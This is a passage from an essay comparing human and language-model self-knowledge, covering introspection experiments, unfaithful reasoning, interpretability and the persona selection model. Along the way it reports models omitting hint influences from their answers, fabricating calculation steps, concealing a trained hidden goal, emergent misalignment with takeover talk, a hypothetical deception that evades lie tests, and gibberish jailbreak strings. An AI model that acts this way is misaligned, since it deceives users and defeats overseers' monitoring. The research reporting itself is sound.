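Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They also accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the causes of a decision differ from the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might correctly report that the last pair felt smoothest when she compared them, without knowing that it felt smoothest because it came last. Other critics reanalysed a related experiment and concluded that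 people did have some access to their mental processes. The stocking experiment therefore shows that people can miss an influence on their choice, which matters to an applicant worried about her accent, but it doesn't show that people know nothing about how they decide.

The position of an option also affects language models' choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave models example questions in which the first option was always correct. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, but generally gave other reasons for their answers.

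In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The researchers asked each model the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. Nisbett and Wilson could not retest the same person without the influence in this way. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only a minority of cases.

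*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports tests of 12 open models on 498 exam questions, each with one of six kinds of misleading hint, such as a user's opinion or a visual pattern. The models produce a long "thinking" text and a separate answer for the user. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4 percent of those cases, the thinking text revealed the hint's influence but the answer left it out. The rate ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash, so the omission is not inevitable in language models.

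The count includes every case in which a model's wrong answer matched the hint. On a question with four options, a model that answers incorrectly for some other reason will pick the hinted option about a third of the time, so some of these hints may not have affected the answer. The figure also measures something different from Anthropic's test, which counted omissions from the reasoning itself. A company that monitors the thinking text could catch many of the omissions in the newer study, but a customer who sees only the answer could not.

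*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that the written reasoning of reasoning models is generally more faithful than that of other models, though not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found the same for hints that appeal to a user's opinion.

But reasoning can also be too flexible to explain a model's answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The two pieces of reasoning were 96 percent as similar as when the answer stayed the same, and usually only the final statement of the deciding factor changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. When nearly the same argument leads to opposite answers, something outside the argument probably made the difference.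 Developers now report that reasoning text is becoming less reliable as evidence of how a model reached its answer.

### A patient's shovel and Claude's arithmetic

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In a 1970s experiment, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed each half of one such patient's brain a different picture. The left half, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. He then picked out related pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but when the researchers asked why he had chosen it, he said that people use a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

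The part of his brain that controls speech had no information about the snow, so he could not report the real reason for choosing the shovel. He gave a sensible reason anyway, with no sign of doubt. But few such patients exist, and their brains were unusual even before surgery. Later researchers have disputed how completely the operation divides a person's awareness. The case shows that someone can explain an action fluently without knowing its cause, but it doesn't show how often people with intact brains do so.

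Claude's account of its own arithmetic is similar. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers used attribution graphs, which also revealed the Texas step, to find two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. The model then combines the results.

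Suppose the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. The exact path uses only the final digits, and 6 + 9 is 15, so the sum ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 95. The model can add the numbers this way without carrying a 1.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such a guide, so it had no reason to develop the same method for both.

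A person asked how they added two numbers might also recite the school method, taking the question as a request for a justification. The graphs also capture only part of what the model computes, so they cannot rule out a carrying step elsewhere. Still, the paths they show are very different from the method Claude described. An accurate answer could have been much shorter. Nisbett and Wilson mention that people who have just recalled their mother's maiden name can usually say only that it came to them.

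In a more troubling example, Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which the model can't easily calculate. Claude sometimes claimed to have done the calculation, although the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, inventing intermediate steps that led to the hinted answer.

### Choices that nobody made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87 percent of the switches at the time, and that 70 percent were still undetected after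 the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the wrong face had.

Those features can't explain why they had picked the other face. The result may also cast doubt on the reasons people gave when there was no switch. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the two sets of reasons did not differ significantly on measures such as certainty, detail and emotion. People may invent many of their reasons even for choices they did make, or these measures may be too crude to separate real reasons from invented ones.

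Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have replicated "choice blindness" in many domains, and other experiments have extended it to tastes, smells and political opinions. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, however, presents evidence from behaviour and pupil size that people detect some switches without reporting them. If so, they may know more about their choices than the original experiment suggested, and perhaps keep quiet out of politeness or self-doubt. But this doesn't make their explanations more accurate, because they still defend a choice they didn't make.

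Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried something similar on Claude. He inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", as though Claude had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When he also added a pattern of activations associated with bread before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional.

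Claude did better than most of Johansson and Hall's participants at disowning a choice it had not made, but its task was easier because "bread" made no sense in the conversation, whereas either face was a plausible choice. Claude also changed its account when the researcher altered only its earlier activations and left the text the same. Its account therefore depended partly on its internal state, which the researcher could manipulate to make Claude claim a word it had not chosen.

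### Whether models notice injected concepts

Lindsey's main experiment tested this access more directly. He found a pattern for a concept such as "dust" by recording the model's activations when someone asked about dust and subtracting the average for other words. In a later conversation, he used this pattern to steer the model at one layer, with varying strength. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" this way, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To pass, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Otherwise it could have inferred the injected thought from its own repeated mentions of dust.

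Opus 4.1 passed about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models in public use reported one. Lindsey also checked that injections did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

Most trials failed, however. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the injections, two of 50 responses suggested introspection. He also warns that the model may have made up many of the details it gave, such as how the intrusion felt.

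Others have since repeated the experiment on open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the main result in Qwen-32B. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested two much larger models on 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B before and after removing a direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests.

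| Model | Study | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal removed | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

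Each rate for Qwen and Llama is from the layer that gave the best result, and Qwen's two rates are from different layers. The studies also used different injection strengths and excluded incoherent answers in different ways, so the table can't be used to rank the models. But it shows that models often detected an injection without being able to name it.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 percent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is, and then guess a likely answer. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who can know they prefer one pair of stockings and still have to guess why.

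Some of the detections may be less impressive than they look. At one setting where Qwen often reported injections, it also claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either claim, so a general readiness to say "yes" does not explain the whole effect. But at other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

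### What the models are detecting

The study of Gemma traced part of the mechanism. By default, "gate" features in later layers make the model answer that it detects nothing. Features in layers soon after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress these gates, much as features for familiar names suppress Claude's "can't answer" features. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and where in the text it locates the change. The reports therefore have internal causes and don't just repeat what people in the training data say about their thoughts.

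These causes may have little to do with self-observation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that a program could print a warning whenever its activations became unusually large. It would detect many injections without representing anything about its own thoughts. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with an injection was also unusual, so a model could pass by detecting that something was odd.

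To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, the models still could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

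This is the best objection to the claim that models monitor their own thoughts. It may not apply equally to Claude, because Singh and colleagues could not test the version Lindsey used. Lindsey also injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. Models could often name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly. They could therefore distinguish the concept from the sentence, which an alarm could not do, but this does not show that they knew how each had got there.

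### Self-knowledge and outside observers

Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses, and the same comparison works for models. If a model has special access to itself, it should describe or predict itself better than another model can from the same outside evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the "privileged access hypothesis".

Results conflict on whether models can describe themselves better than they can describe other models, or than other models can describe them. In one experiment described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) likewise reports that leading models have privileged access to how they will act. But when researchers asked models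 whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Models were also no better at estimating the randomness setting used for their own output than the one used for another model's.

A model can also appear to know about its internals when it has only understood the question. In an earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words did just as well. When they changed the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer determined them, the models' accuracy fell almost to chance. The positive results on behaviour are harder to dismiss this way, but they may show only that a model can work through a hypothetical situation and predict what it would do, which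 a person can also do without knowing why they would do it.

### Rewarded words and readable activations

People and models can both give plausible explanations of a decision without access to its cause. They learn to do this differently. Parents and teachers reward children for good explanations, but they cannot directly strengthen the brain connections that produced them. Developers do something close to this when they adjust a model's weights according to what it writes.

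Training can teach a model to deny having thoughts, or to claim them, whether or not the words match anything inside it. Removing Gemma's tendency to refuse made it report almost six times as many injections, which suggests that its training had suppressed many correct reports. But Gemma also needed training to make correct reports reliably. The base version reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials whether or not there had been one, and Gemma learned to tell the difference only after training that compared better and worse responses.

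*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives an especially clear example of a model failing to report its internal state. The researchers injected a pattern associated with pain, which changed the model's behaviour and could still be detected where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, however they asked, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The experiment shows that the lack of reports was poor evidence about the model's internal state, though it does not show that the model felt pain.

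Researchers could discover this because they can check a model's words against its activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), they altered the activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and asked it whether anything had changed. It gave the same answer every time, even though its activations contained the information needed to tell altered trials from unaltered ones. The model's confidence in its answer was somewhat more informative. In a randomly chosen pair of one altered and one unaltered trial, confidence was lower on the altered trial about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

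Anthropic used the same kind of check on a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found features related to it in the model's activations. Nobody can yet do this for a loan officer who hides his dislike of an applicant or is unaware of it.

Researchers can check a model's descriptions of itself against measurements of the network, so they can also train it by rewarding accurate descriptions instead of merely plausible ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can learn to describe their internal representations and mechanisms faithfully, and whether access to their own internals helps. But researchers can grade only descriptions of what they already know how to measure, and a model trained this way might keep guessing about everything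 else.

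## How alien large models are

Claude added 36 and 59 using a method that schools don't teach, then explained its answer with the standard school method. The method seems alien because few people would add this way, but the inaccurate explanation seems human because people also invent explanations. Calling a model "alien" can mean several different things, and evidence for one may not support another.

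A large model could be alien in its origin and architecture, that is, in how it came to exist and what it is made of. It could be alien in its concepts, if it divides the world into categories that people don't have, or in its procedures, if it combines familiar concepts in steps that no person would follow. It could also be alien in its character and goals, if it acts in ways that would make no sense in a person. A pocket calculator is alien in its origin and procedures, since it is made of silicon and adds in binary, but it works with the same numbers as we do and has no goals.

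People often call language models alien because nobody can read them, but opacity doesn't show that a model is alien. Jack Lindsey told Scientific American that the inside of Claude 4 is so entangled that it takes a lot of work to pull anything apart. Nobody can read a human loan officer's brain either. Programmers do understand every line of a traditional chess program, yet it plays in a way no person ever has, by examining millions of positions before each move.

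A language model's fluent, friendly prose doesn't show that it works like a person inside. Developers train language models to predict human text and then to give answers that people like, so if the training works, the model will write like a person either way.

### Origin and architecture

Language models are alien in origin and architecture. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* lists the main differences. Models did not evolve, usually have no body, and exist in separate episodes that someone can pause and restart. A company can copy a model and run the copies in parallel. Models also learned language first, whereas a child sees, touches and gets hungry long before it can talk. A coding model can write a whole file from top to bottom without tiring, but it starts the next session with no memory of the file unless someone has saved notes for it.

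These differences are a reason not to assume that a model resembles us, but it still might in some respects. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, yet both fly by flapping their wings. Language models also learned mostly from human writing, which gives them something in common with us that a visitor from another planet would lack. Jeffrey reports in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that Josh Batson says people grow these models rather than build them. How a model turns out may depend more on the writing it learns from than on the design of its network.

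### Whether networks converge on the same concepts

Networks might arrive at the same concepts because they all learn about the same world. This is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Quanta Magazine summarised it in January 2026 as the claim that models may be converging on a single way to represent the world as they grow more powerful, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are like shadows of a more basic reality. Photographs of dogs and sentences about dogs would be two such shadows, and a network would have to learn what dogs are like to predict either well enough.

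Researchers can test this by comparing the distances between activations. They can't compare the activations directly, because unit 12 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 12 in another. Suppose that in one network the distance from "dog" to "wolf" is 1, from "dog" to "car" is 5, and from "wolf" to "car" is 6. In another network the same distances are 10, 48 and 61. The scales differ, but both networks put dogs close to wolves and far from cars, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is almost 1. Researchers can use the same method to compare a network with a brain.

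In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of 17 people who thought about 180 concepts, such as "bird" and "seafood". Each concept appeared in sentences, in pictures, and in clouds of related words. The researchers looked for brain regions that responded similarly to a concept in all three formats, which suggests that these regions respond to its meaning and not to the words or the picture. They then compared these regions with 15 models. They correlated the distances between concepts in the brain regions with those in each model. They also fitted a formula that predicts the brain's response from a model's activations, and tested it on scans not used in the fitting.

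All the models matched the brain better than chance by both measures. Their predictions were also better in brain areas that responded more consistently to meaning, even when those areas responded only weakly to language. So the models seem to have learned something about what concepts mean, not only how people use the words.

But the fitted formula works like a probe, so it doesn't show that a model uses information about meaning the way the brain does. The 15 models also included the smallest version of GPT-2, which can hardly write a coherent page. Passing the test is weak evidence that a model thinks like a person if this version of GPT-2 passes it.

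Researchers can also ask people and models the same questions. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave 77 open models about 35,000 questions each on 128 everyday things, of the form "Which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?" From the answers, they drew a map for each model with similar things close together. They rotated and scaled each map to fit a human map as well as possible, then compared the two. The human map came from 4.7 million judgements by more than 12,000 people.

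Models trained to follow instructions matched people significantly better than models without this training, while size made little difference. Instruction training may make a model's concepts more human, or models without it may be worse at answering questions, which would add noise to their maps.

The most recent evidence counts against broad convergence. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, sorted each model's activations into clusters and treated every cluster as a concept. They then compared models by checking whether both grouped the same pairs of tokens together to the same degree. The groupings agreed strongly among Qwen models of different sizes, but only weakly between a Qwen model and a Llama model of about the same size. The researchers argue that a common older measure can make two networks look very similar even when their individual concepts differ.

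They also gave the models the same sentences in English and Mandarin. The two languages shared concepts most in Qwen, less in Llama and not at all in GPT-2, so whether a model shares concepts between two human languages depends on its training. However, fewer than half the tokens typically fell into any cluster, and many of the clusters were about grammar. The largest model had 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The Platonic hypothesis is about what happens as models become more powerful, so this study can't rule out that much larger ones converge.

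Even complete convergence among models would not show that their concepts are human. They could all be converging on something else.

### The grounding gap

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found signs of this in *The Grounding Gap*, which repeated two psychology experiments on 21 language models. In these experiments, a participant reads an abstract word, such as "justice", and lists whatever comes to mind, perhaps "a courtroom", "anger at a bully", "sharing fairly with friends" and "law". The researchers then sort the answers into categories, which in one experiment were the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and mere association with other words.

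The models gave many more word associations than people did, and far fewer answers about emotions and internal states. Chlapanis and colleagues also measured whether models and people used each category for the same words. For every word, they calculated the share of answers that fell into a category, then correlated the model's shares with people's. Suppose that emotions make up 60 percent of people's answers to "grief", 30 percent to "justice" and 0 percent to "theory", while a model's shares are 40, 20 and 0 percent. The correlation r is 1 even though the model mentions emotions less, because its shares are proportional to people's. A low correlation therefore means that the model brings up emotions for different words than people do.

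Chlapanis and colleagues then repeated an experiment in which participants rate how closely a word relates to 14 things, including colour, emotion and morality. The results were very different.

| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| List properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | about 0.97 |
| List properties of 236 other abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
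| Rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | about 0.89 |

The human figures compare the average answers of two groups. Averaging removes individual quirks, so two individuals would agree much less. A model with a correlation of 0.33 might therefore be no further from the average than an eccentric person. But the models, which came from different companies, agreed with one another much more than with people, so individual quirks don't fully explain the gap. Larger models came closer to people when rating words, but not when listing properties. Another language model had sorted the answers into categories, but sorting a sample by hand changed the average correlation by only about 0.014.

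The measures of concepts test different things. Brain scans can show that a model's activations contain information related to human meanings. Ratings and similarity questions can show that it gives human-like judgements when told what to judge. Lists of properties show what it produces without a prompt that mentions emotion or the senses. Together, the results suggest that models have learned the human categories but don't use them as people do without such prompts. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features related to the senses and social life inside Google's Gemma models, and steering along them made the models list more properties of that kind.

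A low correlation may also reflect a model's writing habits more than its concepts. Someone who had spent years writing dictionary entries might respond to "justice" with "law" and "fairness" and still feel anger at a bully. Conversely, developers could probably train a model to mention anger and racing hearts as often as people do, which would raise its correlation without giving it a body.

### Concepts that people did not have

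People can learn concepts from a model even when those concepts are unfamiliar to them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its activations for chess concepts. They kept the concepts that a second network could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human play. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and were then better at finding its moves in new positions.

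Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice. The researchers also discarded any concept that the second network couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. It does show that an alien network need not be incomprehensible, even if it learned nothing from people. A language model should be easier to understand in this respect, because it learned almost everything from people.

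### Familiar answers by unfamiliar routes

A model with human concepts could still use them in strange ways. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* describes an experiment in which Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Jeffrey describes the experiment differently, as a comparison between the true statement that bananas are yellow and the false one that they are red. Both accounts summarize reporting by MIT Technology Review, so the details of the experiment are uncertain.

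If the mechanisms are separate, a model could answer a question about bananas correctly, then contradict that answer when someone rewords the question. Batson compares this to a book that calls pizza the best food on page 5 and pasta the best on page 17. It would be silly to ask what the book really thinks. The Decoder concludes that expecting a model to have a single coherent view may be just as mistaken.

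People can also reach the same fact in more than one way. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may recognise it when a friend says it. But people usually notice when they contradict themselves, and it bothers them. The book comparison is also too strong, since the pages of a book don't affect each other. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, a single swap of "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude changed its answers to two different questions, so a model can use some of what it represents for several tasks.

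The kinds of errors a model makes can reveal that it works in unfamiliar ways. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* gives the example of the "reversal curse". A model that has learned from its training text who an actor's mother is may be unable to say who that woman's son is. People sometimes forget such things too, but they don't normally store a family relationship in one direction only. The essay criticises people who dismiss every strange error because humans make mistakes too, since the particular mistakes a system makes are evidence about how it works.

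Human-like errors are harder to interpret. A model and a hurried person might both misjudge what a short computer program will print, but there are many ways to get such a task wrong, and they might have made the same mistake only because they are about equally good at it. Correct answers don't show that a predictor works like the thing it predicts, either. A programmer can predict a program's output without imagining the billions of tiny operations a computer would perform to produce it.

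But some of the procedures researchers have found are familiar. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude identifies Texas and then Austin, much as a person might. When it writes rhyming verse, it picks a rhyme before it writes the line. A single model can evidently use familiar procedures for some tasks and strange ones for others.

### The persona selection model

Most of the worry about alien AI concerns character and goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the character of today's AI assistants is much less alien than their machinery. The "model" is their theory about language models, though they say that others had most of the ideas before them.

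The theory begins with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of books, articles, code and online conversations. To predict accurately, it needs some grasp of the people in the text. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he has wanted it for months. To continue the story well, a network has to represent what each wants and knows. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters that a network can simulate in this way, including real people, fictional people, and the robots and computers of science fiction.

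Next, developers turn the network into a chatbot. They give it the text of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and have it continue the Assistant's part. At this stage, the Assistant is just another character whose words the network predicts.

Finally, in post-training, developers adjust the weights to make helpful answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. According to the theory, this mainly changes the Assistant's character. Each training example works like evidence about that character, and the network shifts towards characters who would have given that answer.

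One can express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose a network starts with a 90 percent probability that the Assistant is an honest programmer and a 10 percent probability that it is a malicious one. An honest programmer would slip a security flaw into someone's code 1 percent of the time, and a malicious one 50 percent of the time. After one example of such a flaw, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 percent. If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps to teach a class on security, both programmers would be about equally likely to supply it, and the probability would stay at about 10 percent.

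Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of the idea too strong for the evidence. But the idea explains why they expect a narrow change in training to have wide effects.

### Evidence from strange training

The best-known evidence is a result called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained a language model to insert security flaws into code, and the model then generated text expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world, although this training had included no mention of either. In a related experiment, a model trained to use old-fashioned bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century.

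These results make sense if training changes the character as well as teaching the model to write bad code or name birds, and they are hard to explain otherwise. Someone who sabotages a stranger's code is more likely than most people to wish others harm. The theory also explains why the effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code, as in the security class example. Marks and colleagues compare this to how a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

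Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o in which a feature the researchers called "toxic persona" became more active after this kind of training. Strengthening the feature produced more bad behaviour, and weakening it produced less. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the model seems to have reused something it had learned about villains.

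Another study found a direction in several models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant lies at one end, near helpful professionals, and pushing a model towards the other end can make it behave as if it were not an AI. The direction exists before post-training. Marks and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly selects from characters the network already had.

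The Assistant sometimes borrows too much from those characters. When someone asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, promised to deliver products in person and said it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about concealing its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues doubt that anything in post-training would reward this goal, but it is standard in stories about dangerous AI.

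Some critics say the theory would have fitted the opposite results equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless people, not malicious ones. Suppose the network started with probabilities of 60 percent for a careful programmer, 39 percent for a careless one and 1 percent for a malicious one, and that these programmers would write insecure code 1, 30 and 50 percent of the time, respectively. After one example of insecure code, the probability would be about 91 percent that the Assistant was careless and only about 4 percent that it was malicious. If the model had stayed friendly, a supporter could have said the theory predicted that.

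Supporters reply that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, because they appear for no reason in answers to ordinary requests. The critics say careless programmers write such code every day. The bird names are harder to dismiss, since few people today use them. Still, the critics are right that the theory leaves open which characters are likely for a network to begin with. This makes known results too easy to explain, and predictions made before an experiment would be much more convincing.

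Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that features a model has kept from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it acquired later. In that case, researchers would find mostly reused features even if many others were new.

### Behaviour that fits no character

Large models make some mistakes that don't resemble those of any person. Models good at advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, although gibberish wouldn't persuade an ordinary person.

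Marks and colleagues respond by comparing the network to an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong or may not know any better, but is still writing the character either way. It would be different if the number were part of a coded message to some readers. They think a model's strange mistakes are like the author's ignorance, in that the network is still simulating the Assistant but doing it badly. They compare the gibberish to getting the author drunk.

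This may be correct, but few observations could count against the theory if human-like behaviour shows that the network is simulating a character and inhuman behaviour shows that it is simulating one badly. The exception would be strange behaviour that consistently served a purpose the Assistant doesn't have.

### Whether anything else has goals

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only part of the system with goals. They describe a range of views, with the "shoggoth" at one end. The shoggoth is a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories that has become a popular image of AI. On this view, the network has alien goals of its own and only wears the Assistant as a mask, which it could take off when circumstances changed.

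At the other end, the network resembles a computer's operating system, or the laws of physics in a simulated world. It makes the Assistant's behaviour possible, but any goals belong to the characters. Anyone who fully understood the Assistant's character would therefore know what the system was trying to do.

An intermediate possibility is that a simple "router" chooses which character to use. Suppose that a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Developers train the network to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched to Bob, the system would deceive its users even though neither character lied, and a test for signs of lying in the characters would find nothing.

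There is some evidence on each side. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. An agent with its own plans would have no obvious reason to do this, and Marks and colleagues count it as evidence against the strongest versions of the shoggoth view.

Another experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes in the user's voice. Researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's text. It wrote "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. The effect persisted over many versions of the experiment.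 Before post-training, the same network typically gave each side a probability of about 50 percent.

A pure predictor of text should have treated the coin as fair. The network might have preferences of its own that match the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits might affect everything the network writes. The network might also have learned to predict stories in which things turn out as the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence settles the question.

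Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect characters to supply most of the goals. Training can reuse a network's ability to simulate people with all kinds of aims, so there is little need for it to develop another way to pursue aims, just as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But AlphaZero-style training shows that a network can learn to pursue a goal without any human example, and the more developers train language models by trial and error, the more chances there are for this to happen. Such training grew a great deal during 2025, and Marks and colleagues report, from impression rather than measurement, that the theory did not predict behaviour any worse that year.

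### The actress and the drunks

The best-known argument that large models have alien minds comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the book's online supplement, they ask readers to imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She may become good enough to play any of them, but she doesn't become drunk. Getting drunk would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse one drunk with another.

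A language model has to predict many different people, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this takes different machinery from being any one of them. They say people often predict an angry friend by imagining being angry themselves, which works because the two have similar brains, whereas a network starts with nothing like a brain. They conclude that a chatbot's kind words are a performance, and that whatever produces them isn't very human.

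The argument shows that predicting people does not require being like them, but it is weaker as evidence about what language models are like. An actress has a life outside the theatre, and the two sides disagree about whether a network has anything comparable. The point about drunkenness also applies less well to a chatbot after post-training, which plays one helpful character nearly all the time. Being drunk would interfere with playing many different drunks, but a chatbot could be helpful and still play its character well. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that training a model to play a helpful character need not make it helpful, and that anyone who thinks it does needs to argue for it.

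The evidence about shared features doesn't show whether they or Marks and colleagues are right. A skilled actress would use the same knowledge of drunkenness to predict how a drunk person will behave and to play one. If the features that represent villains in novels also make a chatbot behave badly, the network may have become the character or may only be performing it.

### The case that models are not alien

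At the other extreme, some writers claim that language models are not alien at all. They compare training on human writing to distillation, in which engineers train a small network to reproduce a large one's outputs and the small network often gains much of the large one's ability. Since human writing is the output of human brains, they see a language model as a distillation of many human minds, less alien to us than real extraterrestrials would be. They cite similarities between models and brain scans, as well as the human biases that models pick up, and argue that people and networks both learn mainly by predicting what comes next.

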